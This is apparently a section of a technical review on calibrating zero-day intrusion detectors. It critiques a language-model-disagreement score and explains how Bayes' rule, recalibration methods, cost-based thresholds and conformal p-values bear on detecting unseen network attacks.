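For larger networks, a single pass can replace the repeated ones. *FoMo X* (2026), a paper on general outlier detection, measures how much a network's output varies under dropout, then trains a small additional component to predict that variation in one pass. Computing the score this way takes much less computation, but the component is itself a trained model, so its estimates may be wrong on inputs that differ from its own training data.

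## A zero-day score built from similarity and language-model disagreement

An attack with no labelled examples may still have a written description. In January 2026, Jamshidi and colleagues proposed the Tri-LLM system, a detector that compares network traffic with such descriptions. Its "zero-day score" combines similarity to known attacks with disagreement among three large language models. The score's design and the published numbers give little support for their claim that it is calibrated.

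### Attack prototypes from text

Zero-shot learning means recognising a class from a description, without any examples. *Attribute Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2016) applied it to network attacks by learning attributes from known attacks and using them to identify new ones. Newer systems use text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. *PacketCLIP* (2025) trains on packets and text together to place packets and their descriptions in a shared embedding space.

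The Tri-LLM system works as follows:

1. Each attack gets three descriptions. One covers the attacker's goals and tactics, another the visible symptoms, and another how the attack unfolds and avoids detection.
2. GPT-4o computes an embedding of the first description, DeepSeek-V3 of the second and Llama 3 8B of the third.
3. The average of the three embeddings becomes the attack's prototype, z_a.
4. Training finds a matrix W that turns the features x of a flow into a point Wx near the prototype of its labelled attack.
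5. For a new flow, the system finds the prototype with the highest cosine similarity, c, to Wx.

The disagreement for attack a is the average distance between its three embeddings:

D_a = (‖z₁ − z₂‖ + ‖z₁ − z₃‖ + ‖z₂ − z₃‖) / 3

The zero-day score then combines the disagreement for the nearest prototype with the flow's lack of similarity to it:

zero-day score = λD + (1 − λ)(1 − c)

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5 and D is 0.2, a flow with a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.15, and one with a cosine of 0.3 scores 0.45.

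Step 4 uses federated learning, in which several organisations train on their own traffic and send only their model weights to a server. The server averages the weights, giving more influence to participants that report a lower training error. Jamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes honest reporting. This method of averaging could also reduce the influence of a participant with unusual traffic, which may be the one that has seen a new attack.

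### The reported gains

Jamshidi and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked some of its parts:

| Version | Zero-shot accuracy | AUROC | Zero-day score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated closed-set classifier | 61.3% | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Federated prototypes without text | 68.9% | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Tri-LLM without disagreement | 75.2% | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Tri-LLM without trust weights | 77.1% | 0.86 | 0.26 |
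| Full Tri-LLM system | 82.8% | 0.91 | 0.17 |

Jamshidi and colleagues attribute part of the gain to disagreement, since accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower without it. But in the published equations, the disagreement term D appears only in the zero-day score. It affects neither the training of W nor the choice of the nearest prototype, so removing it should not change which attack the system names. D could affect accuracy if accuracy referred to a yes-or-no decision based on the zero-day score. However, they also attribute the same 82.8% to a threshold on similarity alone.

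The last column also oddly counts a lower zero-day score as better, although the score is supposed to be high for zero-day attacks. The zero-shot design may explain this. If the system recognises an unseen attack from its description, the flow lies near that attack's prototype and gets a low score, so better recognition lowers the score.

The score could still flag an attack that matches no description, but that would be a different task from the zero-shot classification in the second column. Jamshidi and colleagues do not say which cases count as positive for the AUROC, so the AUROC could measure how well the system separates unseen attacks from known ones, attacks from benign traffic, or wrong predictions from right ones.

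### Disagreement that does not depend on the flow

The language models in the Tri-LLM system receive only descriptions of attacks and not the flow itself, unlike the models in an ordinary ensemble. An engineer could therefore calculate every value of D before any traffic arrived, and every flow matched to the same prototype gets the same value.

Suppose D is 0.3 for port scans and 0.1 for denial-of-service attacks, and λ is 0.5. A typical port scan with a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. An unusual flow whose nearest prototype is denial of service, with a cosine of 0.7, scores 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. The port scan scores as high as the unusual flow only because the descriptions of port scans produced more scattered embeddings. Among flows matched to the same prototype, D adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

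The similarity part also cannot detect a change in the overall scale of a flow's processed features. The published algorithm multiplies these features by W, and cosine similarity depends only on direction. If every processed feature becomes 100 times larger, Wx becomes 100 times longer but points the same way. The flow keeps the same cosine, nearest prototype and zero-day score, however far it now lies from the training data.

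### Comparing embeddings from different models

D is hard to interpret even as a measure of how well the models understand an attack. Each model embeds a different description, so part of the distance comes from differences in the text. A passage about an attacker's goals should differ from one about network symptoms even if all the models understand the attack perfectly. Giving all three models the same passage would remove this problem.

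The embeddings also come from different spaces. Llama 3 8B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024), while DeepSeek-V3 uses vectors of 7,168 (*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*, 2025). Vectors of different lengths must be converted to a common size before they can be averaged or subtracted, and Jamshidi and colleagues describe no such conversion.

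Equal length would not make two models' vectors comparable, because the same position can mean different things in each. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine between different models' embeddings of the same text. For seven of the ten pairs in its main comparison of five models, the average was between −0.03 and 0.04. The other three pairs, all of models derived from the language model BERT, had averages of 0.38 to 0.68. After Jha and colleagues trained a translator between the embedding spaces, the averages for all pairs rose to between 0.74 and 0.92.

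If the three Tri-LLM embeddings are also nearly at right angles, D depends almost entirely on their lengths. The mean lengths in the paper are 1.145 for GPT-4o, 1.042 for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.221 for Llama 3. By Pythagoras' theorem, the GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 embeddings would then be √(1.145² + 1.042²), or about 1.55, apart. D, the average distance over the three pairs, would be about 1.61 for nearly every attack, whether or not the models agreed about its meaning.

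The average embedding may still be useful as a prototype. If two attacks have similar embeddings within each model, their averages will usually be similar too, even if the models' spaces are unrelated. The lack of alignment is therefore a more serious problem for D than for c.

### Numbers that contradict the formulas

Several of the published values are impossible under the paper's own definitions:

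| Quantity | Reported value | Possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine, correct predictions | 1.47 | At most 1 |
| Mean cosine, incorrect predictions | 1.12 | At most 1 |
| Mean disagreement, D | 0.00112 | At least about 0.12 |
| Mean zero-day score, full system | 0.17 | Below 0.002, given the reported cosines and D |

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it cannot exceed 1. Without that division, values such as 1.47 would be possible, but they would also depend on the vectors' lengths.

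The lower limit on D comes from the triangle inequality. Two vectors with lengths 1.145 and 1.042 must be at least 0.103 apart, even if they point in the same direction. The other two pairs must be at least 0.076 and 0.179 apart, and the average of the three is 0.119. The reported mean is about 100 times smaller, so the calculation must have included a rescaling that the paper does not describe.

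The reported cosines also make the zero-day score negative for most settings. For example, a cosine of 1.47 with λ at 0.5 gives a score of about −0.23. No λ between 0 and 1 can produce the reported mean of 0.17 from these values, so the score must come from other values or a different calculation.

Even if the reported values are correct on some other scale, D would have little effect on the zero-day score when λ is 0.5. D ranges from 0.00109 to 0.00116, which changes the score by at most 0.000035. The difference in mean similarity between correct and incorrect predictions changes it by 0.175, which is 5,000 times as much. The two would have equal influence only if λ were about 0.9998.

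Adding D would also have a negligible effect on the AUROC. The similarities have standard deviations of 0.21 for correct predictions and 0.27 for incorrect ones. If both groups follow a bell curve, similarity alone separates them with an AUROC of about 0.85, close to the 0.84 reported without disagreement. With λ at 0.5, adding D could correct the order of only about one pair in 20,000, too few to raise the AUROC to 0.91.

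### Why a falling line does not show calibration

Jamshidi and colleagues base their claim of calibration mainly on a trend. They sorted the test cases by D and calculated the average confidence, which they define as similarity to the nearest prototype:

| Disagreement, D | Mean confidence |
|---|---|
| Below 0.00110 | 1.56 |
| 0.00110 to 0.00113 | 1.52 |
| 0.00113 or more | 1.46 |

Confidence falls as disagreement rises, which the paper describes as calibrated uncertainty. But the trend cannot establish calibration, because neither column shows how often the predictions were correct. If a detector's confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.95 to 0.90 over three equal groups while its accuracy stayed at 60%, the trend would be just as smooth, but the expected calibration error (ECE) would be about 0.35.

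Because D is a property of the prototype, the trend may not reflect how uncertain individual flows are. It could arise if, for any reason, flows matched to some attacks fit their prototypes less closely than flows matched to others.

However, Jamshidi and colleagues also found that accuracy was higher among participants in the federated training with higher average disagreement. It was 89.1% in the low-disagreement group, 90.4% in the middle group and 91.8% in the high group. If the same pattern held for individual flows, the system would become less confident as it became more accurate. But the correlation between disagreement and accuracy is extremely weak, at 0.075, so disagreement explains only about 0.6% of the variation in accuracy.

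In their experimental results, Jamshidi and colleagues report neither ECE nor a reliability diagram, the standard plot of accuracy against confidence. They also don't name a traffic dataset, so other researchers cannot repeat the test. They list as a limitation that their evaluation focuses on "semantic-level behavior" instead of raw packet or flow features, so it is unclear what kind of traffic data, if any, the system received.

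### What a sound test would compare

A sound test would use a public dataset, withhold whole attack families from training, and keep the prototypes and projection fixed while changing the score. It would mainly compare c alone, D alone and the two combined. If the combination did no better than c alone, the language models' disagreement would add nothing.

The test should also include disagreement that depends on the flow. For example, engineers could train a separate projection into each language model's space and find the attack nearest to the flow in each one. If the nearest attack were a port scan in one space and a password attack in another, the disagreement would be specific to that flow. The three spaces would not need to match, because this method compares attack names instead of vectors.

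Research on image classification shows why random text would be a useful control. In *Waffling around for Performance* (2023), random words and characters worked about as well as GPT-3's class descriptions, or better, across eleven benchmarks. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) found that randomly assigning descriptions to the wrong classes gave results similar to those from a language model's own assignments, and better ones on two datasets.

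Random prototypes might work well for known attacks, because training can map labelled flows to almost any set of distinct points. They should be useless for withheld attacks, since nothing connects the new traffic to its random prototype. If accuracy on withheld attacks stayed high with random prototypes, the descriptions could not be responsible for it.

The withheld attacks should include some without descriptions, because only those test whether the score can flag an attack that nobody has described. For attacks with and without descriptions, evaluators would need to measure the ranking, report false alarms, and compare the stated probabilities with actual outcomes.

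### Later and similar systems

Jamshidi's later system, described in *Semantic Multi-Agent Intrusion Detection for IoT*, calculates disagreement separately for each input. One GPT-5.3 agent proposes an explanation of the traffic, and a second writes three to five variants that an attacker might use to avoid detection. A third agent checks how far the variants differ from the original explanation, and a fourth makes the decision and assigns a risk score.

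Jamshidi tested this system on a small set from the CICIoT2023 dataset, with 354 benign samples and 352 attacks from seven families. When Jamshidi withheld one family at a time, the system detected 87.9% of the unseen attacks on average. One of the paper's tables implies that it detected 98.6% of attacks when all the families were known, but another gives lower rates for the same families, averaging about 90%. Withholding a family therefore lowered detection by about 11 percentage points or only 2, depending on the table.

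The risk score distinguishes attacks from benign traffic, but not new attacks from known ones. It averaged 0.28 for benign samples, 0.862 for known attacks and 0.857 for withheld ones.

Jamshidi reports an ECE of 0.041 for the whole test set, with no separate figure for withheld families. Even this number is doubtful, because the system's accuracy and confidence imply that it should be at least 0.05, allowing for rounding. The system was right 95.9% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91 when right and 0.73 when wrong, so its overall average confidence was about 0.90. The ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between that average and the accuracy. The system also takes about 27 seconds per sample, so it could process only about 3,200 samples a day running one analysis at a time.

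*TriFusion-IDS* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) provides the alignment that the Tri-LLM system lacks. It uses a single text model, BERT, and trains the traffic and text embeddings to match in a shared space. It classifies a flow by comparing it with the description of benign traffic and with the average of all the attack descriptions, including those of unseen attacks.

Zhao and Zhong trained their model on one dataset and tested it on others with different attacks. With the larger of two data sizes, the model trained on UNSW-NB15 was 95.7% accurate on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the successor to CIC-IDS2017, but only 64.0% accurate on ToN-IoT. TabNet, a neural network for tables that used no descriptions, was 63.8% accurate on ToN-IoT. Zhao and Zhong's model had a much higher F1 score there, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, at 57.9% compared with TabNet's 46.2%. When they trained on ToN-IoT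 and tested on UNSW-NB15, TabNet had the higher F1 score, at 62.9% compared with 60.0%.

These results do not show how much the description of a new attack contributes, because the system averages it with all the other attack descriptions, and TabNet differs from the system in its whole design as well as in its use of text. Accuracy and F1 also do not measure calibration.

*A Calibrated and Explainable Bimodal Machine Learning Framework for Hybrid Intrusion Detection* also tests recalibrated scores on withheld attack families, but that test uses AUROC, which does not measure calibration.

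## Turning a score into a threshold or a probability

A security team can flag every flow whose novelty score exceeds a threshold, or try to convert the score into the probability that the flow comes from an unseen class. Known traffic is enough to set a threshold with a predictable false-alarm rate, but nobody can say how many unseen attacks the threshold will catch. Estimating the probability also requires information about attacks that nobody has recorded.

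### The two unknowns in Bayes' rule

Suppose a share π of all flows comes from unseen classes. Let f_U(s) be the density of the score s among those flows, meaning how commonly they score close to s, and let f_K(s) be the density among flows from known classes. The probability of novelty follows in four steps:

1. Flows that come from unseen classes and score s make up π f_U(s) of the traffic.
2. Flows that come from known classes and score s make up (1 − π) f_K(s).
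3. Every flow belongs to one of these two groups, so their sum covers all flows that score s.
4. Dividing the first amount by the sum gives the probability that a flow scoring s is from an unseen class:

P(unseen | s) = π f_U(s) / [π f_U(s) + (1 − π) f_K(s)]

The same rule is simpler when written as odds:

P(unseen | s) / P(known | s) = π / (1 − π) × f_U(s) / f_K(s)

The likelihood ratio, f_U(s) / f_K(s), is the factor by which the score changes the odds. Engineers can estimate f_K by scoring known traffic held out of training, but they have no direct data on π or f_U. Incident logs include only the attacks that someone noticed, and π can jump whenever attackers find a new technique.

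The results that Matejek and colleagues report for SAFE-NID show how much f_U depends on the attack. For each withheld attack, they give the share of packets above two thresholds, which 5% and 15% of familiar packets exceed. These figures give the average likelihood ratio above the higher threshold and between the two:

| Network and withheld attack | Ratio above the 5% threshold | Ratio between the 5% and 15% thresholds |
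|---|---|---|
| Transformer, SSH-Patator | 20 | 0 |
| Transformer, Infiltration | 15.6 | 2.1 |
| Fully connected network, SSH-Patator | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Fully connected network, FTP-Patator | 1.4 | 5.5 |

With the transformer, a score between the thresholds doubles the odds of an attack like Infiltration but practically rules out one like SSH-Patator. With the fully connected network, the highest scores are weaker evidence of FTP-Patator than the scores just below them. That result varied widely over the ten data splits, but it means that a higher score does not always make novelty more likely.

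### Stand-ins for attacks nobody has seen

Engineers can estimate f_U from the scores a detector gives to an attack withheld from its training. This assumes that future attacks will score like the withheld one. Pooling several withheld classes helps only if the next attack resembles a typical member of the pool. The deployed detector also differs from the one used for the estimate, because it normally trains on every available class, including those withheld earlier.

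Synthetic outliers are artificial inputs, such as random feature values or distorted copies of known flows. Using them assumes that real attacks fall where the generator puts its examples. Random values tend to produce unrealistic flows, such as three packets carrying 40 megabytes, so they concentrate f_U at extreme scores and make an attack that resembles normal traffic look familiar. Slightly distorted copies have the opposite bias because they lie close to known classes.

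The probability depends on which attacks stand in for the unseen class. Suppose 2% of known flows score within a certain range and one flow in 1,000 comes from an unseen class. If 40% of the stand-in attacks score in that range, a flow there has a 2% chance of being new. If only 4% of them do, the chance is 0.2%.

A third option, outlier exposure, uses real examples from outside the known classes during training or tuning. Matejek and colleagues consider this impractical for zero-day attacks, because defenders cannot count on having even a few packets from a new attack in advance. In their tests, ODIN, a novelty score that normally needs such examples for tuning, performed poorly without them.

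### Why most flagged packets are harmless

A threshold simplifies the calculation because only two rates matter. If a detector flags a share r of unseen attacks and a share a of familiar traffic, and there are R familiar packets for every unseen one, then

P(unseen | flagged) = r / (r + R × a)

The SAFE-NID safeguard, which scores packets by their density in one of the classifier's hidden layers, gives these results at a 5% false-alarm rate:

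| Withheld attack | Familiar packets per attack packet | Attack packets flagged | Share of flagged packets that belong to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 1,953.5 | 77.9% | 0.8% |
| FTP-Patator | 1,623.9 | 100% | 1.2% |
| SSH-Patator | 645.8 | 100% | 3.0% |

The test has 1,953.5 familiar packets for every Infiltration packet, so a 5% false alarm rate produces about 98 false alarms for every 0.78 Infiltration packets caught. Over the whole test, the detector flags about 11,600 Infiltration packets and raises 1.46 million false alarms. The AUROC of 0.967 does not reflect this imbalance, because AUROC does not depend on how common each kind of packet is.

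Raising the permitted false-alarm rate to 15% would catch 99.2% of the Infiltration packets, but only 0.3% of the flagged packets would belong to the attack. For that share to reach 50%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.04% with detection still at 99.2%.

Analysts do not have to read every packet separately, and a tool that grouped alerts by connection could combine thousands of attack packets into one case. It would also group the false alarms, so its effect on the proportions of attacks and false alarms is hard to predict. The ratios in the table come from a laboratory dataset, so the shares would be different on a working network.

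### Three ways to recalibrate a score

Recalibration fits a function that turns a finished model's scores into better probabilities. It needs labelled examples that the model did not train on.

Temperature scaling adjusts all the probabilities with a single number, T:

1. Collect the logits that the model gives to the held-out examples.
2. Divide every logit by T and apply softmax.
3. For each example, take the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, then average the results.
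4. Choose the T that makes this average as small as possible.

For the flow whose logits of 6, 1 and 0 gave benign traffic a probability of 0.991, a T of 2 changes the logits to 3, 0.5 and 0 and lowers that probability to 0.883. A T below 1 would raise it above 0.991. The predicted label stays the same either way because the order of the classes does not change.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two settings, a and b:

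p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

Engineers use an optimiser to find the a and b that make the held-out labels most probable. If a is 2 and b is −3, scores of 1, 2 and 3 become probabilities of 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95. With more than two classes, they can fit one curve per class and rescale the results so they add up to one.

Isotonic regression does not assume a particular curve, only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Suppose six held-out flows, sorted by score, have these labels, with 1 for an attack:

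| Score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The labels at 0.4 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average. It repeats this until no value is lower than the one before it. The result is a step function that can follow almost any rising pattern, but the method needs a lot of data. Here it gives every score above 0.8 a probability of 1, based on only two flows.

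*CALIBURN* (Youssef, 2026) applied isotonic regression to the score of a detector that watches a stream of flows for sudden changes. The original score is the probability that a change has just begun, and a scheduled backup can raise it as easily as an attack can. Recalibration lowered the Brier score by 30% on LITNET-2020, a dataset from a real academic network, by 32% on CIC-IDS2017 and by 63% on UNSW-NB15.

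The largest improvement came on UNSW-NB15, where the detector was least useful, with an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance. About 64% of the test flows were attacks. Changing the predicted probability for every flow from near 0 to 0.64 would lower the Brier score by about 64%, so the calibrator may have learned little more than how common attacks were.

### Recalibration before and after a new attack has labels

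Alalawi tested whether recalibration could repair the large errors on the NSL-KDD test file, with its 17 new attack types. One set of calibrators learned from held-out records in the training file. Another learned from a quarter of the test file, or 5,636 labelled records, and Alalawi evaluated it on the rest. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on the test file:

| Classifier | No recalibration | Temperature scaling, fitted on the training file | Isotonic regression, fitted on the test file |
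|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.209 | 0.211 | 0.058 |
| Random forest | 0.170 | 0.205 | 0.064 |
| XGBoost | 0.206 | 0.208 | 0.042 |

Recalibrating on familiar data did not help. XGBoost was already almost perfectly calibrated on that data, so the calibrator had little to correct. Temperature scaling made the random forest's probabilities more extreme, which increased the model's overconfidence on the test file.

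Labels from the test file helped a great deal. For XGBoost, recall on Remote-to-Local attacks rose from 8% to 55%, while recall on normal traffic fell only from 97% to 95%. Most of the reduction in calibration error needed few labels:

| Labelled records from the test file | ECE for XGBoost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 |
| 100 | 0.047 |
| 250 | 0.037 |
| 500 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 5,000 | 0.040 |

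Each sample of 100 contained 43 normal records and 57 attacks, including four to eight of the 17 new types, so the types in the sample were no longer unseen to the calibrator. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a team could correct its probabilities after finding and labelling some new attacks.

Collecting such a sample from a working network would take much longer. If one flow in 2,000 were an attack, a random sample of 100 flows would contain no attacks about 95% of the time. Analysts could label suspicious flows instead, but the sample would no longer show how common attacks are.

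Better probabilities also do not guarantee better detection. When Alalawi withheld Fuzzers from the UNSW-NB15 training data, the model caught 40% of them. After recalibration on a sample that included labelled Fuzzers, it caught 34%. One explanation is that many Fuzzers have the same scores as benign flows. Recalibration gives flows with the same score the same probability, so it cannot separate them. If most flows with a given score are benign, the correct probability of attack is below the default threshold of 0.5, and the model misses the Fuzzers among them.

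### Thresholds based on costs

If the probabilities are trustworthy, the threshold follows from the costs of the two mistakes. Youssef derives it by comparing expected losses. Raising an alert on a flow with attack probability p costs C_FP × (1 − p) on average, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent costs C_FN × p, where C_FN is the cost of a missed attack. An alert is worthwhile when silence would cost more, which means

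p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) = 1 / (1 + C), with C = C_FN / C_FP

If a missed attack is 10 times as costly as a false alarm, the probability threshold is 1/11, or about 0.091. If it is 50 times as costly, the threshold is about 0.020. *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) also bases its threshold for the probability of an incident on relative costs.

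Alalawi measured what happens when the probabilities are wrong. These are the average costs per record on the NSL-KDD test file when a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1:

| Decision rule | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Original score, threshold 0.5 | 1.97 | 2.12 |
| Original score, threshold 1/11 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| Original score, threshold tuned on labelled test records | 0.13 | 0.11 |
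| Recalibrated score, threshold 1/11 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

About 43% of the test records are normal, so flagging every record would give a cost of 0.43. XGBoost's cost was almost four times as high when it used its original probabilities and the threshold that is supposed to minimise cost.

Tuning the threshold alone achieved nearly all the savings. This is expected for a yes-or-no decision, because a calibrator that preserves the order of the scores has the same effect as moving the threshold. If it maps a score of 0.002 to 0.091, a threshold of 0.091 on the new scores flags the same records as a threshold of 0.002 on the old ones. For the random forest, recalibration did worse than tuning, and the gap widened to 0.35 against 0.12 when a miss cost 20.

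Recalibration still has some advantages. A team that revises its estimate of the costs can calculate a new threshold without searching again. Recalibrating each class separately can also change which class has the highest probability, which is how the model recovered so many Remote-to-Local attacks. But both methods used the same labelled records from the test file, and neither can be used until someone has labelled the new traffic.

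### What conformal p-values guarantee

Conformal methods give up on the probability of novelty and control the false-alarm rate instead. They need held-out examples of known traffic, called the calibration set, and any novelty score. The p-value of a new flow is

p = (1 + number of calibration flows that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the size of the calibration set. Suppose there are 19 calibration flows. If three of them score at least as high as the new flow, its p-value is 4/20, or 0.20. If none do, it is 1/20, or 0.05.

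With 19 calibration flows, a rule that flags p-values of 0.05 or less flags only flows that score above all 19. If the new flow is ordinary known traffic, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so the rule flags it at most 5% of the time. This holds for any model and any score distribution, provided the flows are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the new flow in among the calibration flows would not change the probabilities.

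The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over many possible calibration sets. With one set of 19 flows, the actual rate could be well above or below 5%, and a larger set reduces this variation. A team that wants a 1% limit needs at least 99 calibration flows, since the smallest possible p-value with n flows is 1/(n + 1).

This argument does not involve unseen attacks. The p-value uses f_K but not π or f_U, which Bayes' rule also needs, so a p-value of 0.05 does not mean that a flow has a 95% chance of being new. The guarantee is also the same whether the score catches nearly every unseen attack or almost none.

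Another version of the method returns a set of plausible labels. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, uses it with language models fine-tuned to classify traffic. The set includes every label whose probability is high enough compared with the calibration data. It is guaranteed to contain the true label at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 95%. This guarantee does not hold for an unseen attack, because the true label is not among the options. The set may be empty, which Li treats as a reason to ask a human. But if the classifier gives an unseen attack a 0.991 probability of being benign, the set will normally contain only "benign", which looks like a confident answer.

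Attackers can also break the guarantee for known classes by changing their traffic so that it no longer matches the calibration set. When the attacker could query the model's score directly, the share of prediction sets that contained the true label fell by up to 19 percentage points. Li proposes calibrating on traffic altered the way the attacker is expected to alter it, which restores the guarantee if that expectation is right. The other proposal is to use only features that the attacker cannot influence, which lowers accuracy by 7 to 14 percentage points.

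### From Transcend to its successors

Transcend (2017) and Transcendent (2022) brought conformal p-values to malware classification. They used the values to decide when to distrust a prediction, and treated a large number of distrusted predictions as a sign that the data had changed since training. *FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts Transcendent's methods to network traffic and adds automatic retraining.

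FIRCE scores each prediction as 1 minus the probability of the predicted class. It compares that score with the scores of calibration flows from the same class and rejects the prediction if its score is above the class's threshold. Separate thresholds are useful because a probability of 0.95 may be normal for one class and unusually low for another. When FIRCE detects a change in the traffic, it retrains the classifier and recalculates the thresholds from recent traffic.

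FIRCE uses the classifier's own confidence as its score, so it will accept an unseen attack that the classifier labels benign with high confidence. A conformal method could use a similarity or disagreement score instead, and its ability to detect unseen attacks would then depend on that score.

The version Barrett and colleagues recommend trains one model instead of several, which cut running time by 60% to 64% on two public benchmarks. However, the published algorithm calculates calibration scores on the data used to fit the model. Models usually fit their training examples better than new ones, so ordinary new flows could exceed the thresholds more often than the theoretical guarantee allows.

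The main test used traffic from ten household devices, with a flooding attack called HULK added after training. All four versions of FIRCE had F1 scores of at least 0.9998. But the training data already included another flood of web requests, and one version scored 0.9999 without retraining, so HULK may not have differed much from the attacks in the training data. Barrett and colleagues leave the detection of unseen attack families to future work.

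Youssef uses a related method, conformal risk control, to turn an alert budget into a threshold. With 999 benign validation flows and a limit of 1% false alarms, no more than nine of those flows can score above the threshold. Isotonic regression can cause a problem here because it gives many flows identical values. If 3% of the benign flows share the highest value, the threshold must be above that value to keep false alarms under 1%. Youssef found that the procedure can then meet the limit by raising no alerts at all.

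### Threshold rules in use

Detectors also use simpler rules. Suppose 999 familiar flows have a median novelty score of 0.02, and half of them score within 0.005 of the median. Ninety score above 0.035, 50 above 0.05 and 9 above 0.08. The highest score is 0.40.

| Rule | Threshold | Familiar flows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Median plus three times the typical deviation | 0.035 | 90 |
| Top 5% of familiar scores | 0.05 | 50 |
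| Conformal p-value of 0.01 or less | 0.08 | 9 |
| More extreme than every familiar flow | 0.40 | 0 |

All but the last rule would flag an attack that scored 0.10.

*Zero-X* (Amara korba, Boualouache and Ghamri-Doudane, 2024) uses the first and last of these rules in a system for connected vehicles. An autoencoder first flags flows with high reconstruction error. Its threshold is the median error plus a multiple of the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median. A few extreme flows barely affect either number. A second model then compares each flagged flow with the known attack types and labels it unseen if the model's confidence is below the lowest confidence in the training set.

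Using the minimum training-set confidence as the threshold rarely flags a known attack as new, but it makes the threshold depend on a single example. One mislabelled or very odd training flow can lower the threshold so far that most new attacks are classified as known. The published algorithm also contradicts the description. It uses distance instead of confidence but still takes the minimum, so it would label a flow unseen only if the flow matched a known attack at least as closely as every training example did.

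In this system, an attack that the autoencoder misses never reaches the second model. Amara Korba and colleagues also store the flows that the autoencoder classifies as benign and use them for later retraining, so a missed attack could become a training example of normal traffic.

*Adaptive Decision-Level Intrusion Detection for Known and Zero-Day Attacks* (2026) gives each known class its own threshold and adjusts it during use:

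new threshold = old threshold − 0.01 × (0.90 − estimated recall)

If the system estimates that it is catching 70% of web attacks, it lowers the threshold for web attacks from, say, 0.300 to 0.298. It always keeps the threshold between 0.05 and 0.95.

With these adjustments, recall on web attacks rose from 91.4% to 99.3%, while precision, the share of web-attack alerts that were correct, fell from 89.4% to 64.8%. Recall was calculated from the true labels, so the paper treats the gain as an upper bound. In deployment, the system would have to estimate recall from its own confidence, and that estimate could be high even while the classifier was confidently labeling new attacks as normal.

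A separate part of the system looks for unseen attacks among flows that the classifier considers normal. It caught 87.5% of two withheld attack classes, with false alarms on only 0.19% of normal flows. At one attack flow per 2,000 normal ones, about 19% of flagged flows would be attacks, compared with 0.8% for SAFE-NID on Infiltration. The two systems used different datasets and units, but the calculation illustrates how much a low false-alarm rate matters. When two other pairs of classes were withheld, the detection rate was 90.6% for one and 97.0% for the other, so a defender could not have known the rate in advance, even with similar false-alarm rates.

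Youssef adds a final step that decides when flagged flows should interrupt someone. It sends the most urgent alert only if the rate of flagged flows exceeds 14.4 times an agreed budget over both the past hour and the past five minutes. With a budget of 1,000 flagged flows an hour, that means more than 14,400 in the past hour and more than 1,200 in the past five minutes. A flood of traffic could easily reach those numbers, but an intruder who triggers a few flags a day would not.

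## Measuring calibration when the true class is missing from the label set

To check a classifier's probabilities, a security team must compare them with how often its answers are correct. A closed-set classifier cannot give a correct answer for an attack from an unseen class, because that class is not among its labels. The team can still check a threshold by counting alerts.

Suppose a test has 900 flows from known classes. A classifier labels each of them with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 95% right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The evaluator then adds 100 flows from an unseen attack. The classifier labels these with a confidence of 0.95 too, and all 100 labels are wrong. Accuracy falls to 855 / 1,000 = 0.855, and ECE rises to 0.95 − 0.855 = 0.095.

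That 0.095 depends on the test as much as on the classifier. If a share u of the flows is unseen and nothing else changes, accuracy is 0.95 × (1 − u) and

ECE = 0.95 × u

The same classifier has an ECE of about 0.001 when one flow in 1,000 is unseen and 0.475 when half of them are.

Adding unseen attacks can even lower the ECE. A second classifier might also be right on 95% of known flows but always state a confidence of 0.855. Its ECE is 0.095 on the known flows and falls to zero when the evaluator adds the 100 unseen ones, even though it misclassifies all of them. This classifier is calibrated for a network where one flow in ten is unseen, whereas the first is calibrated for a network with no unseen flows. An ECE therefore means little unless the evaluator states the share of unseen inputs.

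Lower confidence helps only up to a point, because with K known classes the highest probability is always at least 1/K. A classifier with five known classes therefore assigns a confidence of at least 0.2 to a wrong answer for every flow from an unseen class.

### What counts as a correct answer

The result also depends on the labels. Suppose the first classifier labels 60 of the 100 unseen flows as attacks and the other 40 as benign. It puts 30 of those 60 in the right broad category, such as "denial of service" for a new flood. The table also includes a different detector that can answer "unknown" and does so for 80 of the 100 flows. For simplicity, every confidence is 0.95 and the results on known flows stay the same.

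| What the evaluator accepts | Correct among 100 unseen flows | Accuracy on all 1,000 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the exact class | 0 | 0.855 | 0.095 |
| The right broad category | 30 | 0.885 | 0.065 |
| "Attack" instead of "benign" | 60 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| "Unknown" (different detector) | 80 | 0.935 | 0.015 |

The first three rows describe identical predictions. Counting any attack label as correct makes sense if an analyst will inspect the flow after any alert, but it hides that the alert may name the wrong attack.

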